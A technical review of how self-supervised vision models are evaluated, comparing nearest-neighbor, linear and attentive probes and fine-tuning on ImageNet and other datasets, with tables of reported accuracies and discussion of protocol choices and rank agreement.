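Many early self-supervised networks were trained on tasks such as reordering shuffled pieces of a photograph, predicting how far it had been rotated, or coloring a grayscale version. Researchers compared these networks by fitting a linear classifier to each frozen layer, as Zhang, Isola and Efros did in 2016 for a network that colors photographs. The best layer was often before the last one, presumably because the last layers had specialized in the training task. Later methods produced better features at the end of the network, and a single linear-probe score there became the usual main result.

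The nearest-neighbor score came from Wu and colleagues, who in 2018 trained a network to tell each photograph apart from all the others by comparing it with stored feature vectors. It was natural to classify new photographs by searching the same stored vectors. Later work modeled its scoring on their weighted vote among the nearest neighbors.

In 2021, Caron and colleagues reported both scores for DINO. They treated the nearest-neighbor score as a result in its own right because it was surprisingly close to the linear score. With a small vision transformer, the nearest-neighbor probe scored 74.5% and the linear probe 77.0%, even though the nearest-neighbor probe fits no parameters.

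By 2026, papers routinely report both scores, though some do not. For example, *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé et al., 2026) reports only linear scores in its main ImageNet comparison and uses nearest-neighbor scores in smaller experiments on 100 of the ImageNet classes.

### The neighbor protocol today

A vision transformer outputs a vector for each patch and one for the CLS token, an extra input that corresponds to no patch and whose vector serves as a summary. Most neighbor probes use the CLS vector from the last layer. ResNet-50 has no CLS token, so they use the average of its final grid instead. In both cases they leave out the projection head.

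In a typical procedure, De Plaen and colleagues resize each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, crop the central 224 × 224 pixels, and run the network once on the result. The ten or twenty nearest neighbors by cosine similarity then vote on the label of each of the 50,000 test photographs.

Other groups choose different settings. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) scales the vectors to unit length and uses a weighted vote. *DINO-MX* (Gokmen and Bumgardner, 2025), a toolkit for training image networks on medical data, typically uses only five neighbors.

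| Paper | Features | Vote | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Plaen and colleagues | final features | majority | better of 10 and 20 |
| *Two Global Crops Suffice* | CLS token | neighbor lookup | 10 |
| *When Softmax Fails at the Top* | encoder output | weighted, τ = 0.1 | 50 |
| Fuller and colleagues | better of CLS and average patch | weighted, τ tuned | tuned |
| Gokmen and Bumgardner | embedding vectors | majority | typically 5 |

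Nearest-neighbor scores can also differ in what they count as correct. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* mainly reports recall at *k*, which counts a query as correct if at least one of its *k* neighbors has the right label. For *k* = 1 this is the same as one-neighbor accuracy, but for larger *k* it is much easier to satisfy than a vote among the same neighbors. With ten equally common classes, 50 neighbors picked at random would include the right label with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 99.5%, so recall at 50 can't be compared with the accuracy of a vote among 50 neighbors.

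Researchers choose *k* by a small search, and it matters which images they use for it. ImageNet's official test labels are not public, so nearly all researchers report accuracy on the validation set, and many also choose their settings on it. Fuller and colleagues tune *k* and the temperature for each network and dataset on the same images they use for the final score. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* avoids this by setting aside 20% of the labelled training images for choosing settings.

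Choosing the best setting on the test images probably inflates ImageNet scores only slightly. At 80% accuracy, the sampling error of a score on 50,000 photographs is about 0.18 percentage points. Picking the best of 100 equally good settings would add about 0.45 points on average if their errors were independent, and less in practice, because probes with similar settings misclassify mostly the same images. On a test set of 2,000 images, the same choice could add as much as 2.2 points.

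### The linear protocol today

De Plaen and colleagues train the linear probe for 100 passes over the training photographs. In each pass, they cut a new random crop, which may be as small as 8% of the photograph's area, from every photograph. They enlarge the crop to 224 × 224 pixels and flip it half the time. They adjust the weights after every 512 crops and lower the learning rate gradually toward the end.

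The linear probe also often gets more numbers per photograph than the nearest-neighbor probe. DINO's protocol, which De Plaen and colleagues adopt for transformers, joins the CLS vectors of the last four layers for the small network (ViT-S). For the medium-sized one (ViT-B), it joins the last CLS vector to the average of the patch vectors. Both give the probe 1,536 numbers, while the last CLS vector alone has 384 for ViT-S and 768 for ViT-B. *CODI* (2026), which presents another training method for transformers, uses only the last layer's CLS vector, as does *Two Global Crops Suffice*.

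De Plaen and colleagues also standardize each feature before linear fitting, so that one learning rate works for all their networks. They don't mention doing so for the neighbor search. The two probes in this protocol can therefore differ in layers, crops and scaling as well as in how they classify, so comparing their scores is a poor controlled experiment on geometry. The scores are still a reasonable way to compare networks if every network goes through the same procedure.

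Linear probe scores vary little between fits. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) fitted each linear probe three times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy was between 0.04 and 0.11 points. A neighbor probe has no randomness once the network is fixed.

Retraining the network changes the score more. In *Why Prototypes Collapse*, Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) used the official code to reproduce a DINO network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), but with lower numerical precision and a different order of photographs. Its nearest-neighbor accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 69.7% in the original paper. A half-point difference between two methods, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better, even if both probes are perfectly repeatable.

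Both probes also work on single patches. *CODI* fits linear probes that label every patch for segmentation, and others that sort patches into 256 depth ranges, then converts the result to a distance. *Two Global Crops Suffice* matches marked points, such as an animal's ear, between two photographs by finding the patch with the most similar vector. A match counts as correct if its distance from the true point is within a tenth of the image's longer side. These tests can distinguish networks that score similarly on whole images, because a good summary vector doesn't guarantee good patch vectors.

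### When borrowed settings fail

A published recipe for training a linear probe may suit one network but not another, so copying it can make a comparison unfair. Arteaga and colleagues had this problem with a method related to DINO.

DINO compares each crop's vector with learned reference vectors, called prototypes, and trains the network so that two crops of a photograph resemble the same prototypes. Arteaga and colleagues found that most of these prototypes become near-copies of one another. They counted only 908 distinct prototypes among the 60,000 in a released DINO network, treating vectors within about 13 degrees of each other as the same. They then developed a training procedure that keeps all prototypes distinct and added it to CARP, another method that uses prototypes.

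The change improved CARP's neighbor accuracy from 67.7% to 69.1% with ResNet-50. But when they applied DINO's linear settings to their own networks, the linear scores were substantially lower than they had expected from the neighbor scores. They then searched over many settings instead, and the linear score with ResNet-50 was 75.3%, the same as for the original CARP.

Their explanation is that DINO's settings suit networks whose prototypes have collapsed. They point out that DINO and iBOT, a successor that also predicts hidden patches, do well with these settings. CAPI and DINOv2, which have more varied prototypes, use much wider searches, with 30 configurations for CAPI and more than 100 for DINOv2. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the methods differ in many other ways and Arteaga and colleagues did not vary the prototypes while keeping everything else fixed. A version of iBOT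 with 96% distinct prototypes in its small network also has the highest linear score in their comparison, 80.5% with ViT-B, so varied prototypes clearly do not prevent a high linear score once the settings fit.

A linear probe's score depends partly on how many configurations a group tries. De Plaen and colleagues use one fixed setting, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues use seven linear heads, and DINOv2 chooses from over a hundred configurations. *CODI* trains several linear classifiers and reports the one with the best validation accuracy. If one group searches widely and another reuses existing settings, the difference between their scores partly reflects how much each searched.

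Arteaga and colleagues recommend judging their networks mainly by neighbor accuracy. This avoids the problem, but it also favors their method, which improves the neighbor score but not the linear one. Another remedy is to run the linear fit until its convex loss stops falling, so that the settings hardly matter. Arteaga and colleagues do roughly this in some of their other experiments, using up to 150 iterations of L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss and chooses its own step sizes. This removes the need to choose a learning rate, but it requires saved features and therefore gives up random crops.

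### Paired scores on ImageNet

The table lists both scores, in percent, for a range of methods. MULAN, De Plaen and colleagues' own method, extends BYOL with small crops and partly hidden photographs. The row for CARP uses the version with distinct prototypes. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on ImageNet alone, MAE for about 160 epochs and DINOv3 for about 200, so their rows don't describe the released MAE and DINOv3 models. ViT-L and ViT-H are larger transformers.

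| Method | Network | Neighbors | Linear | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 69.9 | 9.7 | De Plaen and colleagues |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 6.3 | De Plaen and colleagues |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 67.5 | 75.3 | 7.8 | Arteaga and colleagues |
| MULAN | ResNet-50 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 5.8 | De Plaen and colleagues |
| DINO | ViT-S | 74.5 | 77.0 | 2.5 | Arteaga and colleagues |
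| CARP | ViT-S | 75.3 | 76.4 | 1.1 | Arteaga and colleagues |
| DINO | ViT-B | 76.1 | 78.2 | 2.1 | Arteaga and colleagues |
| iBOT | ViT-B | 77.1 | 79.5 | 2.4 | Arteaga and colleagues |
| MULAN | ViT-B | 74.2 | 78.3 | 4.1 | De Plaen and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | ViT-L | 82.2 | 83.4 | 1.2 | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues |
| MAE | ViT-B | 27.1 | 68.0 | 40.9 | De Plaen and colleagues |
| MAE | ViT-L | 31.4 | 60.3 | 28.9 | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues |
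| MAE | ViT-H | 36.6 | 66.3 | 29.7 | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues |

The linear score is higher than the nearest-neighbor score in every row. Apart from MAE, the gap runs from about 1 to 10 points, and it can vary between networks with the same architecture. On ResNet-50, DINO leads SimSiam by 5.4 points on the linear probe and 7.3 on the nearest-neighbor probe, although DINO had also trained for longer. Longer training alone narrowed BYOL's gap from 7.6 points after 200 epochs to 6.3 after 1,000.

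Changing the training task can narrow the gap between the two scores with less training. When De Plaen and colleagues added small crops to BYOL, with a separate prediction layer for each type of crop, the neighbor score after 200 epochs rose by 6.4 points to 69.5% and the linear score by 4.0 points to 74.7%. A small crop may show only an animal's fur, and the network has to match it to the whole animal. This plausibly draws different photographs of the same kind of animal together, which would help the neighbor probe more than a linear probe that can already pick out the useful directions.

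DINO's gap is also much smaller with transformers than with ResNet-50, even though the linear probe gets extra features from the transformers. Vector length may be one reason. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per photograph, which gives a linear probe more features to use but also adds more irrelevant directions to the distances in a neighbor search. However, BYOL's gap barely changes, from 6.3 points with ResNet-50 to 5.8 with ViT-B, so vector length can't be the only reason.

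When the gap between the two scores is small, the neighbor score can miss improvements that the linear probe still detects. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues start training with a shallow network and add layers as they go, which saves computing time. For DINOv3, this raised linear accuracy from 83.40% to 83.73%, a gain several times the variation between seeds. Segmentation on ADE20K improved by about a point, and the typical error in estimated depth fell from 46.5 to 45.2 centimeters. Neighbor accuracy went from 82.17% to 82.16%, so a researcher who used only that score would have seen no benefit except the saved computing time.

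### MAE on whole images

MAE is the clear exception in the table. Its linear score with ViT-B is 68.0%, not far below SimSiam's, but its neighbor score is only 27.1%. SimMIM scores even lower, at 56.7% and 16.1%. As with the patch vectors of the same networks, a few high-variance dimensions that have little to do with the labels probably explain much of the drop in neighbor scores.

Larger versions of MAE score somewhat higher on the neighbor probe, as the rows for ViT-L and ViT-H show. Adding layers during training also helped. The best schedule for doing this with ViT-L raised the linear score from 60.3% to 63.6% and the neighbor score from 31.4% to 33.9%, with a fifth less computation. The linear score was still about 30 points higher than the neighbor score.

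The protocol matters at least as much. Fuller and colleagues standardize the features before the neighbor search, choose *k* and the temperature for each network, and use the average patch vector where it beats the CLS vector. After 200 epochs, their Half-Swingers network reached about 50% nearest-neighbor accuracy on ImageNet, 8.6 points above their MAE. Their MAE therefore scored roughly 40%, well above the 27.1% in the table, even though it was the same size and had probably trained for much less time. The two MAE networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with what happened when Vanyan and colleagues rescaled MAE's patch features.

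MAE's features are especially weak when the reference set has few examples per class. Fuller and colleagues tested this on a larger version of ImageNet with 10,450 classes and only ten stored photographs of each. Half-Swingers beat MAE there by 2.2 points after 800 epochs, compared with 4.2 points on ordinary ImageNet. Fuller and colleagues describe the 2.2-point gain as the larger one in relative terms, which would mean that MAE's score with ten examples per class is less than about half its score on ordinary ImageNet.

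On a test with handwritten characters, the network has to match a new character to one of 20, given a single example of each. MAE got 48% right, Half-Swingers 77% and Full-Swingers 83%. Guessing would give 5%, so MAE's features do contain information about the characters, but they do not reliably place similar characters close together. A single example per class also gives a linear probe little to learn from, so a network for this kind of use needs features whose distances already reflect similarity.

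After 800 epochs, Half-Swingers scores 4.2 points higher than MAE with a nearest-neighbor probe but 1.1 points lower with a linear probe. Fuller and colleagues chose each method's training recipe by its average over ten tests, most of them based on neighbors or retrieval, and fitted linear probes only to the chosen recipes. This is understandable, since they had trained 81 networks and tested them on 67 datasets, too many combinations to run a hundred passes on each. But the selection may have lowered every method's linear-probe score, possibly by different amounts.

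They then raised neighbor accuracy on ImageNet by another 5.3 points with a short extra round of training, in which the network reconstructs a photograph using the summary of a different photograph with similar features. This gain calls for some caution because the training works directly on the relation that the neighbor probe measures. It would help to know whether the linear score also rose.

### Medical images, where neighbors win

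Gokmen and Bumgardner report the opposite pattern. They tested released DINO and DINOv2 networks on four sets of small medical images, either as they were or after 2,000 further steps of self-supervised training. The neighbor probe scored higher than the linear probe in every case. They put its advantage at 10–25 points on images of blood cells and bowel tissue, but the gaps in their detailed results range more widely, from 4 to 60 points.

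| DINOv2, small network | Neighbors | Linear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, no further training | 94% | 34% | 60 |
| Blood cells, further training | 99% | 93% | 6 |
| Bowel tissue, no further training | 98% | 62% | 36 |
| Bowel tissue, further training | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Skin lesions, no further training | 76% | 66% | 10 |
| Skin lesions, further training | 76% | 69% | 7 |

Gokmen and Bumgardner conclude that the features have a rich nonlinear structure that a flat boundary cannot capture. This is possible, as with the XOR clusters and the rings, but it seems unlikely for a handful of blood cell types. A linear probe on 384 numbers can separate many clusters, and DINO networks do better with a linear probe than with neighbors even on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

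A simpler explanation is that the linear probe had not finished learning. Gokmen and Bumgardner give no optimizer, learning rate or number of passes for it, so nothing in the paper rules this out, and one set of results points strongly toward it. On skin lesions, the smallest DINO network without further training had a linear accuracy of 0.66, a precision of 0.43 and an F1 score (which combines precision and the share of each class found) of 0.52. Consider a probe that gives every image the same label, where that label is correct for a fraction *p* of the images. If precision and F1 are averages over the classes, weighted by class size, then

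$$\text{accuracy} = p, \qquad \text{precision} = p^2, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

For *p* = 0.66, these are 0.66, 0.44 and 0.52. The linear probe's results almost exactly match those of a constant guess, even though the neighbor probe got 79% right on the same features. A linear probe would behave this way if its weights had barely moved from zero or if its penalty were far too strong.

The other results are also compatible with slow fitting of the linear probe. Training the network further raised the linear score on blood cells from 34% to 93%, while the neighbor score, which was already high, rose by only 5 points. If the extra training mainly made the features larger or more evenly scaled, it would greatly improve the score of an unfinished linear fit and barely change the neighbor score. But the extra training may also have made the classes easier to separate. Fitting the probe on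 standardized features until the loss stops falling would settle the question with little compute.

The neighbor scores may also need checking. On bowel tissue some of them reach 100%, while the best earlier model in Gokmen and Bumgardner's comparison gets 91%. Patches of tissue from the same slide tend to look alike, so if patches from one slide are in both the reference set and the test set, a neighbor search can score well just by matching patches from the same slide. The overlap would also raise the linear probe's scores, but probably by less.

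### Attentive probes

Both standard probes need one vector per image. For a transformer, this is usually the CLS vector or the average of the patch vectors, but neither is ideal for every network. MAE's loss applies only to masked patches, so it doesn't directly train the CLS token to summarize the image. Averaging weights all patches equally, so if a dog covers 10 of 196 patches, only about 5% of the average comes from the dog.

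An attentive probe learns which patches to use. In its simplest form it has one extra vector *u*, of the same length as a patch vector. It scores every patch *h<sub>i</sub>* by its product with *u*, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and passes the weighted average *z* to an ordinary linear classifier:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u \cdot h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u \cdot h_j)}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

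Training fits *u*, *W* and *b* together while the network stays frozen. If the dog's patches get a score of 4 and the background patches get 0, each dog patch counts about 55 times (exp(4)) as much as a background patch. The dog's share of *z* then rises from 5% to about 75%.

An attentive probe can score much higher than a linear one. Demirel and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled video, froze it, and tested it on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips that show 400 kinds of human action. A linear probe scored 43.4% on the averaged patch vectors and 45.7% on the CLS vector, while an attentive probe scored 62.0%. Evidently, much of what the network had encoded about the action was in the separate patch vectors, and a fixed summary lost it or made it hard to extract.

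Groups that train networks to predict missing patches or frames tend to favor attentive probes because this training shapes the patch vectors, while an ordinary linear probe partly tests whether the network also happens to produce a good summary. The attentive score is also closer to the performance someone can expect if they plan to put a small trained module on top of a frozen network.

An attentive probe lacks some of the linear probe's advantages. Its weights α depend on the features, so the output is no longer a sum of the features with fixed weights, and the loss is no longer convex. The result can therefore depend on the starting point and the learning rate. The simple form above adds only 768 weights for a ViT-B, but practical versions often have several sets of attention weights and further layers, which makes it harder to distinguish what the network encoded from what the probe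 learned. Nearest-neighbor probes have no training-free equivalent of attentive pooling, although Fuller and colleagues take a small step in that direction by trying both the CLS vector and the average and keeping the better one.

Mixing these protocols can reverse which model scores higher. Demirel and colleagues report 45.7% on Kinetics-400 for their method and 44.6% for the earlier LeVJEPA. The 45.7% comes from the CLS vector, which their training method regularizes directly, while the 44.6% comes from averaged patch vectors. When both methods use averaged patch vectors, LeVJEPA scores higher, at 44.6% to 43.4%.

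## Do the two probes rank models alike and predict later usefulness?

MAE's linear score on ImageNet can be 40 points higher than its nearest-neighbor score. But a researcher choosing between networks mostly needs to know which network is better, and if both probes rank networks in the same order, the one that needs less compute is enough.

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, tested this on 26 self-supervised models, 17 with a ResNet-50 and nine with a ViT-B. They scored each model on ImageNet with a neighbor probe, with a linear probe, and by fine-tuning the whole network separately on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled photographs. They also used both probes and full fine-tuning on eleven other datasets, including ones of birds, everyday objects, and sketches and paintings of ImageNet's categories.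 They used the same settings for every model, so some scores differ from those published by the models' developers.

To compare two scores, they ranked the models on each and computed the Spearman correlation. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. When Marks and colleagues rescaled each feature to unit variance before using either probe, the neighbor and linear rankings on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.99.

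### Without rescaling

Marks and colleagues also list each model's accuracy without rescaling. The correlation calculated from those numbers is 0.93. The 26 models form 325 pairs, and the two probes order 31 of these pairs differently without rescaling and 13 with it. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent for the models that rescaling affected most, with DINO for comparison.

| Model | Neighbors, raw | Neighbors, rescaled | Linear, raw | Linear, rescaled |
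|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskFeat, ViT-B | 13.7 | 30.0 | 3.7 | 51.7 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 26.6 | 47.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |
| PixMIM, ViT-B | 39.4 | 49.5 | 59.3 | 66.5 |
| SimSiam, ResNet-50 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 38.1 | 69.2 |
| NPID, ResNet-50 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 31.5 | 51.0 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

The first three models learned by predicting hidden parts of images, and rescaling improved their scores on both probes. This improvement fits the earlier finding that a few high-variance dimensions dominate the distances in networks trained this way.

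The results for SimSiam and NPID (the 2018 method of Wu and colleagues) need a different explanation, because rescaling barely changed their neighbor scores. Perhaps all their features are small, which would not affect the neighbors but would slow a linear fit that stops after 100 passes. On Caltech-256, a collection of images of everyday objects, SimSiam's linear probe scored 7.8% without rescaling and 83.9% with it. The neighbor probe scored 69.7% on the raw features, so the 7.8% almost certainly came from an unfinished fit.

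Rescaling features to make the two probes comparable can also make the neighbor classifier worse on some datasets. It lowered SimCLR's neighbor score from 73.1% to 64.2% on Pascal VOC, another set of everyday photographs, and from 27.6% to 18.0% on simple line drawings.

### Why a correlation of 0.99 leaves room for disagreement

Rank correlation does not measure how far apart the two probes' scores are. If three networks score 20%, 50% and 75% with a nearest-neighbor probe and 60%, 70% and 78% with a linear probe, the rank correlation is 1, although the gap between the probes shrinks from 40 points to 3. Among the 26 models, with rescaling, the gap ranges from 2.7 points for DINO with ViT-B to 22.9 for a network trained to predict how far a photograph had been rotated.

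The correlation is also high because the models differ so much in quality. Their rescaled neighbor scores run from 12.4% to 76.0%, so almost any sensible test would rank most pairs correctly. The same five models score highest on both probes, but among those five the correlation is only 0.5.

Some of the disagreements are large. With the nearest-neighbor probe, MAE scores 1.8 points below PIRL, an older ResNet-50 method, but with the linear probe it scores 8.0 points above it. DINO with ViT-B leads BEiT v2, which predicts hidden patches, by 4.9 points with the nearest-neighbor probe and trails it by 0.6 points with the linear probe.

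Researchers usually want to compare models that perform similarly. According to *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), most recent methods improve on their predecessor's ImageNet accuracy by only about one point, so the gains may be due to chance. Marks and colleagues repeated a few of their fits and got nearly the same linear scores each time, but they did not retrain the networks. A correlation across 26 very different models is weak evidence about whether both probes would agree on a one-point improvement.

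Newer results look similar. The 13 pairs of ImageNet scores in the previous section's table, from papers published in 2025 and 2026, have a rank correlation of 0.92. This is only a rough check, because those papers used different protocols and several of the networks date from 2021. The rankings clearly differ in one 2026 comparison, where Half-Swingers scored higher than MAE with a nearest-neighbor probe but lower with a linear probe.

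### Predicting results on other datasets

With rescaling, models' ranks by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet had an average correlation of 0.85 with their ranks on the other datasets. The average was 0.84 when the ImageNet ranks came from the nearest-neighbor probe. Both averages cover ranks on the other datasets by neighbor accuracy, linear accuracy and accuracy after fine-tuning.

The correlations are high partly because probe scores are good at predicting other probe scores. For datasets with new categories, the correlation with later neighbor accuracy was 0.96 for the ImageNet neighbor score and 0.95 for the linear score, but only 0.62 for ImageNet accuracy after full fine-tuning. All the predictions were less reliable when the style of the images changed, for example from photographs to sketches. About half of the eleven datasets are different styles from one collection, ImageNet-D,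 so they are less varied than their number suggests.

Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet best predicted how well a model would do when fine-tuned on other datasets. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a poor predictor even of full fine-tuning on other datasets, with correlations of 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles. Both probes predicted those results better.

Even so, the rescaled probes can miss serious problems. The last column of the table below shows accuracy after fine-tuning on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with about 6,000 training photographs.

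| ResNet-50 model | Neighbors | Linear | Fine-tuned, all of ImageNet | Fine-tuned, 1% of ImageNet | Fine-tuned, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 57.9 | 69.2 | 74.3 | 8.5 | 26.4 |
| SimCLR | 57.2 | 68.1 | 74.6 | 47.6 | 63.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 62.5 | 70.8 | 74.2 | 47.4 | 61.2 |

SimSiam scores about as high as SimCLR on both probes and after full fine-tuning on ImageNet, but it does far worse on the birds, probably because of the scale of its features. Adding a batch normalization layer before the classifier raised its score with 1% of ImageNet from 8.5% to 40.2%. Fine-tuning has enough steps to correct the scale with a million photographs, but not with a few thousand. Rescaling the features before probing hides this problem, which the linear probe's score without rescaling, 38.1%, would have revealed. MaskFeat, SimSiam and NPID have the three lowest scores of all 26 models both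 on 1% of ImageNet and on the birds after fine-tuning.

A good rank correlation doesn't help predict accuracy itself, either. DINO with ViT-B has a neighbor score of 74.9% on ImageNet and 59.6% on the birds, while BEiT v2 scores 70.0% and 20.7%. After fine-tuning on the birds, BEiT v2 is slightly better, at 84.7% to DINO's 83.2%.

The neighbor probe can rank very different models with little compute. Marks and colleagues estimate that scoring one ViT-B on ImageNet takes 1.3 GPU-hours with the neighbor probe, 70 with a linear probe, and 184 with full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 10% of the labels takes 6.5 GPU-hours. The neighbor figure excludes the search itself, which ran on a CPU, and a linear probe on saved features would need much less than 70 hours.

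### Six methods without a clear winner

Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, compared six self-supervised ResNet-50 networks and a supervised one on ImageNet and six datasets with finer categories, such as aircraft models and dog breeds. Besides the two probes, they used k-means clustering, which groups the feature vectors without labels. They matched each cluster to one class to maximize accuracy. They concluded that no method was clearly best.

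The table shows the best self-supervised network in each test, with its accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Linear | Neighbors | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DeepCluster, 75.2 | DeepCluster, 63.7 | MoCo, 38.3 |
| Aircraft | Barlow Twins, 58.5 | DeepCluster, 32.7 | DeepCluster, 13.9 |
| Cars | DeepCluster, 67.8 | Barlow Twins, 26.9 | SimCLR, 8.8 |
| Birds (CUB) | DeepCluster, 69.8 | Barlow Twins, 34.4 | Barlow Twins, 17.1 |
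| Dogs | DeepCluster, 77.8 | DeepCluster, 63.0 | Barlow Twins, 25.9 |
| Flowers | DeepCluster, 94.5 | Barlow Twins, 86.2 | Barlow Twins, 63.7 |
| Birds (NABirds) | DeepCluster, 59.9 | Barlow Twins, 22.3 | Barlow Twins, 11.9 |

The conclusion holds across all three measures, but it is too strong for the linear probe alone. DeepCluster has the highest linear score of the six models on every dataset except aircraft, where it is 0.15 points behind. On the nearest-neighbor probe, either DeepCluster or Barlow Twins scores highest, depending on the dataset.

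These results are compatible with those of Marks and colleagues. On ImageNet, the linear and neighbor rankings of the seven networks have a correlation of 0.96 and differ only in the order of SwAV and Barlow Twins. Two rankings can therefore correlate strongly overall even when the order of the top models often changes. The linear and clustering rankings have a correlation of only 0.57, perhaps because clustering has no labels to show which differences between photographs matter.

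The kind of training can favor one probe. On ImageNet, the supervised network leads DeepCluster by 0.9 points with a linear probe and by 9.7 with a nearest-neighbor probe. On cars, it ranks fourth of the seven with a linear probe but first with a nearest-neighbor probe. Training on labels presumably draws photographs of the same class together, which would help the nearest-neighbor probe more.

Networks with similar scores also make different mistakes. On ImageNet, the linear probes on the self-supervised networks all classified the same 58% of the photographs correctly and the same 16% incorrectly. For the remaining 26%, some probes were right and others were wrong.

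### Choosing a layer instead of a model

Both probes can also compare the layers of one network. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) looked for the layer that best separates classes the network has not been trained to recognize. They fine-tuned six image networks on 15 classes and tested every layer on five others. The new classes were kinds of flowers in one experiment and calligraphers in another, where the task was to tell who had drawn a Chinese character.

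Dyballa and colleagues set *k* to the number of images per class and computed, for each image, the share of its *k* nearest neighbors that belonged to its own class. This measure is stricter than the usual neighbor vote because a perfect score requires each class to form a compact group of its own, while a vote needs only a local majority. They also fitted a linear probe to 500 images from the new classes, tested it on 360 others, and measured how well k-means clusters matched the classes.

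In most cases, the same layer was best on all three measures, and it was often not the last one. The best layer was within the first third of the network in the vision transformer (ViT), but at the end in a related network called Swin. These patterns were similar for flowers and calligraphy.

The two probes agreed about the best layer but did not always rank the networks alike. On the flowers, both put ViT first (90% linear accuracy, 0.36 neighbor share) and Swin last (67% and 0.24). On the calligraphy, the linear accuracies were all between 93% and 97%, too close to rank the networks reliably, while the neighbor shares ranged from 0.47 to 0.57. The neighbor probe can therefore be more informative when the linear probe is close to its ceiling. However, the agreement about layers was judged by comparing curves for six networks on two small sets of classes, without a rank correlation like the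 one Marks and colleagues computed.

### Probing and fine-tuning

Linear probes are less reliable for predicting accuracy after fine-tuning on the same dataset. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues trained many versions of MAE and found that linear-probe and fine-tuning accuracy followed different trends. In one comparison, they varied the depth of the decoder, the small network that reconstructs hidden patches during training and is then discarded. Increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but raised fine-tuning accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%.

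They attribute this to the last layers of an autoencoder specializing in reconstructing pixels. A deeper decoder takes over this work and leaves the encoder's output more useful for recognizing objects. Fine-tuning can adapt those last layers to the new task, so fine-tuned accuracy depends much less on the decoder's depth. The share of the image hidden during training also changed the linear score, by up to 19 points, while fine-tuning worked well with anywhere from 40% to 80% of the image hidden.

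In the main comparison by He and colleagues, the rank correlation between linear-probe and fine-tuning scores across 19 versions is only about 0.35. Most of the fine-tuning scores are within a point of each other, so small random differences can change their order.

Many researchers concluded from such results that networks trained by reconstruction learn powerful but nonlinear features, whose quality a linear probe underestimates. Marks and colleagues argue that much of the difference comes from the architecture, since most reconstruction methods use transformers, while many of the methods that compare whole images use ResNets. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, and the linear probe uses rescaled features.

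| Model | Architecture | Linear | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 68.1 | 74.6 | 6.5 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 2.7 |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 2.8 |
| DINO | ViT-B | 77.6 | 81.3 | 3.7 |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-B | 76.3 | 80.8 | 4.5 |
| MAE | ViT-B | 66.7 | 79.3 | 12.6 |
| MaskFeat | ViT-B | 51.7 | 76.4 | 24.7 |

MAE and SimCLR have similar linear scores, but MAE is 4.7 points better after fine-tuning. Switching DINO or MoCo v3 from a ResNet to a transformer raises fine-tuning accuracy by about the same amount, so MAE's advantage may well come from its transformer architecture. Across all 26 models, fine-tuning scores range from 71.7% to 76.5% for ResNets and from 76.4% to 84.8% for transformers, so ranking the models by fine-tuning score largely sorts them by architecture.

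The training task clearly matters as well as architecture. MAE and DINO both use ViT-B, but MAE is 10.9 points behind DINO with a linear probe and only 2.0 points behind after fine-tuning. The gap between fine-tuning and linear accuracy is therefore about nine points wider for MAE than for DINO, while switching architectures widens it by one or two points. Architecture also can't explain the results of He and colleagues, who used the same encoder, ViT-L, in all 19 versions.

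### Two sources of error in a linear score

A linear probe can score badly because no flat boundary separates the classes or because it has too few labels to find a good boundary. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, developed a way to tell these apart and applied it to 169 image models. It uses four error rates:

- *E*<sub>1</sub> is the training error of a supervised network with the same architecture.
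- *E*<sub>2</sub> is the linear probe's error on its own training images.
- *E*<sub>3</sub> is the probe's error on images that the self-supervised network saw in training but the probe did not.
- *E*<sub>4</sub> is the ordinary test error, on images that neither has seen.

The test error is then a sum of four parts:

$$E_4 = \underbrace{E_1}_{\text{architecture}} + \underbrace{(E_2 - E_1)}_{\text{usability}} + \underbrace{(E_3 - E_2)}_{\text{probe generalization}} + \underbrace{(E_4 - E_3)}_{\text{encoder generalization}}$$

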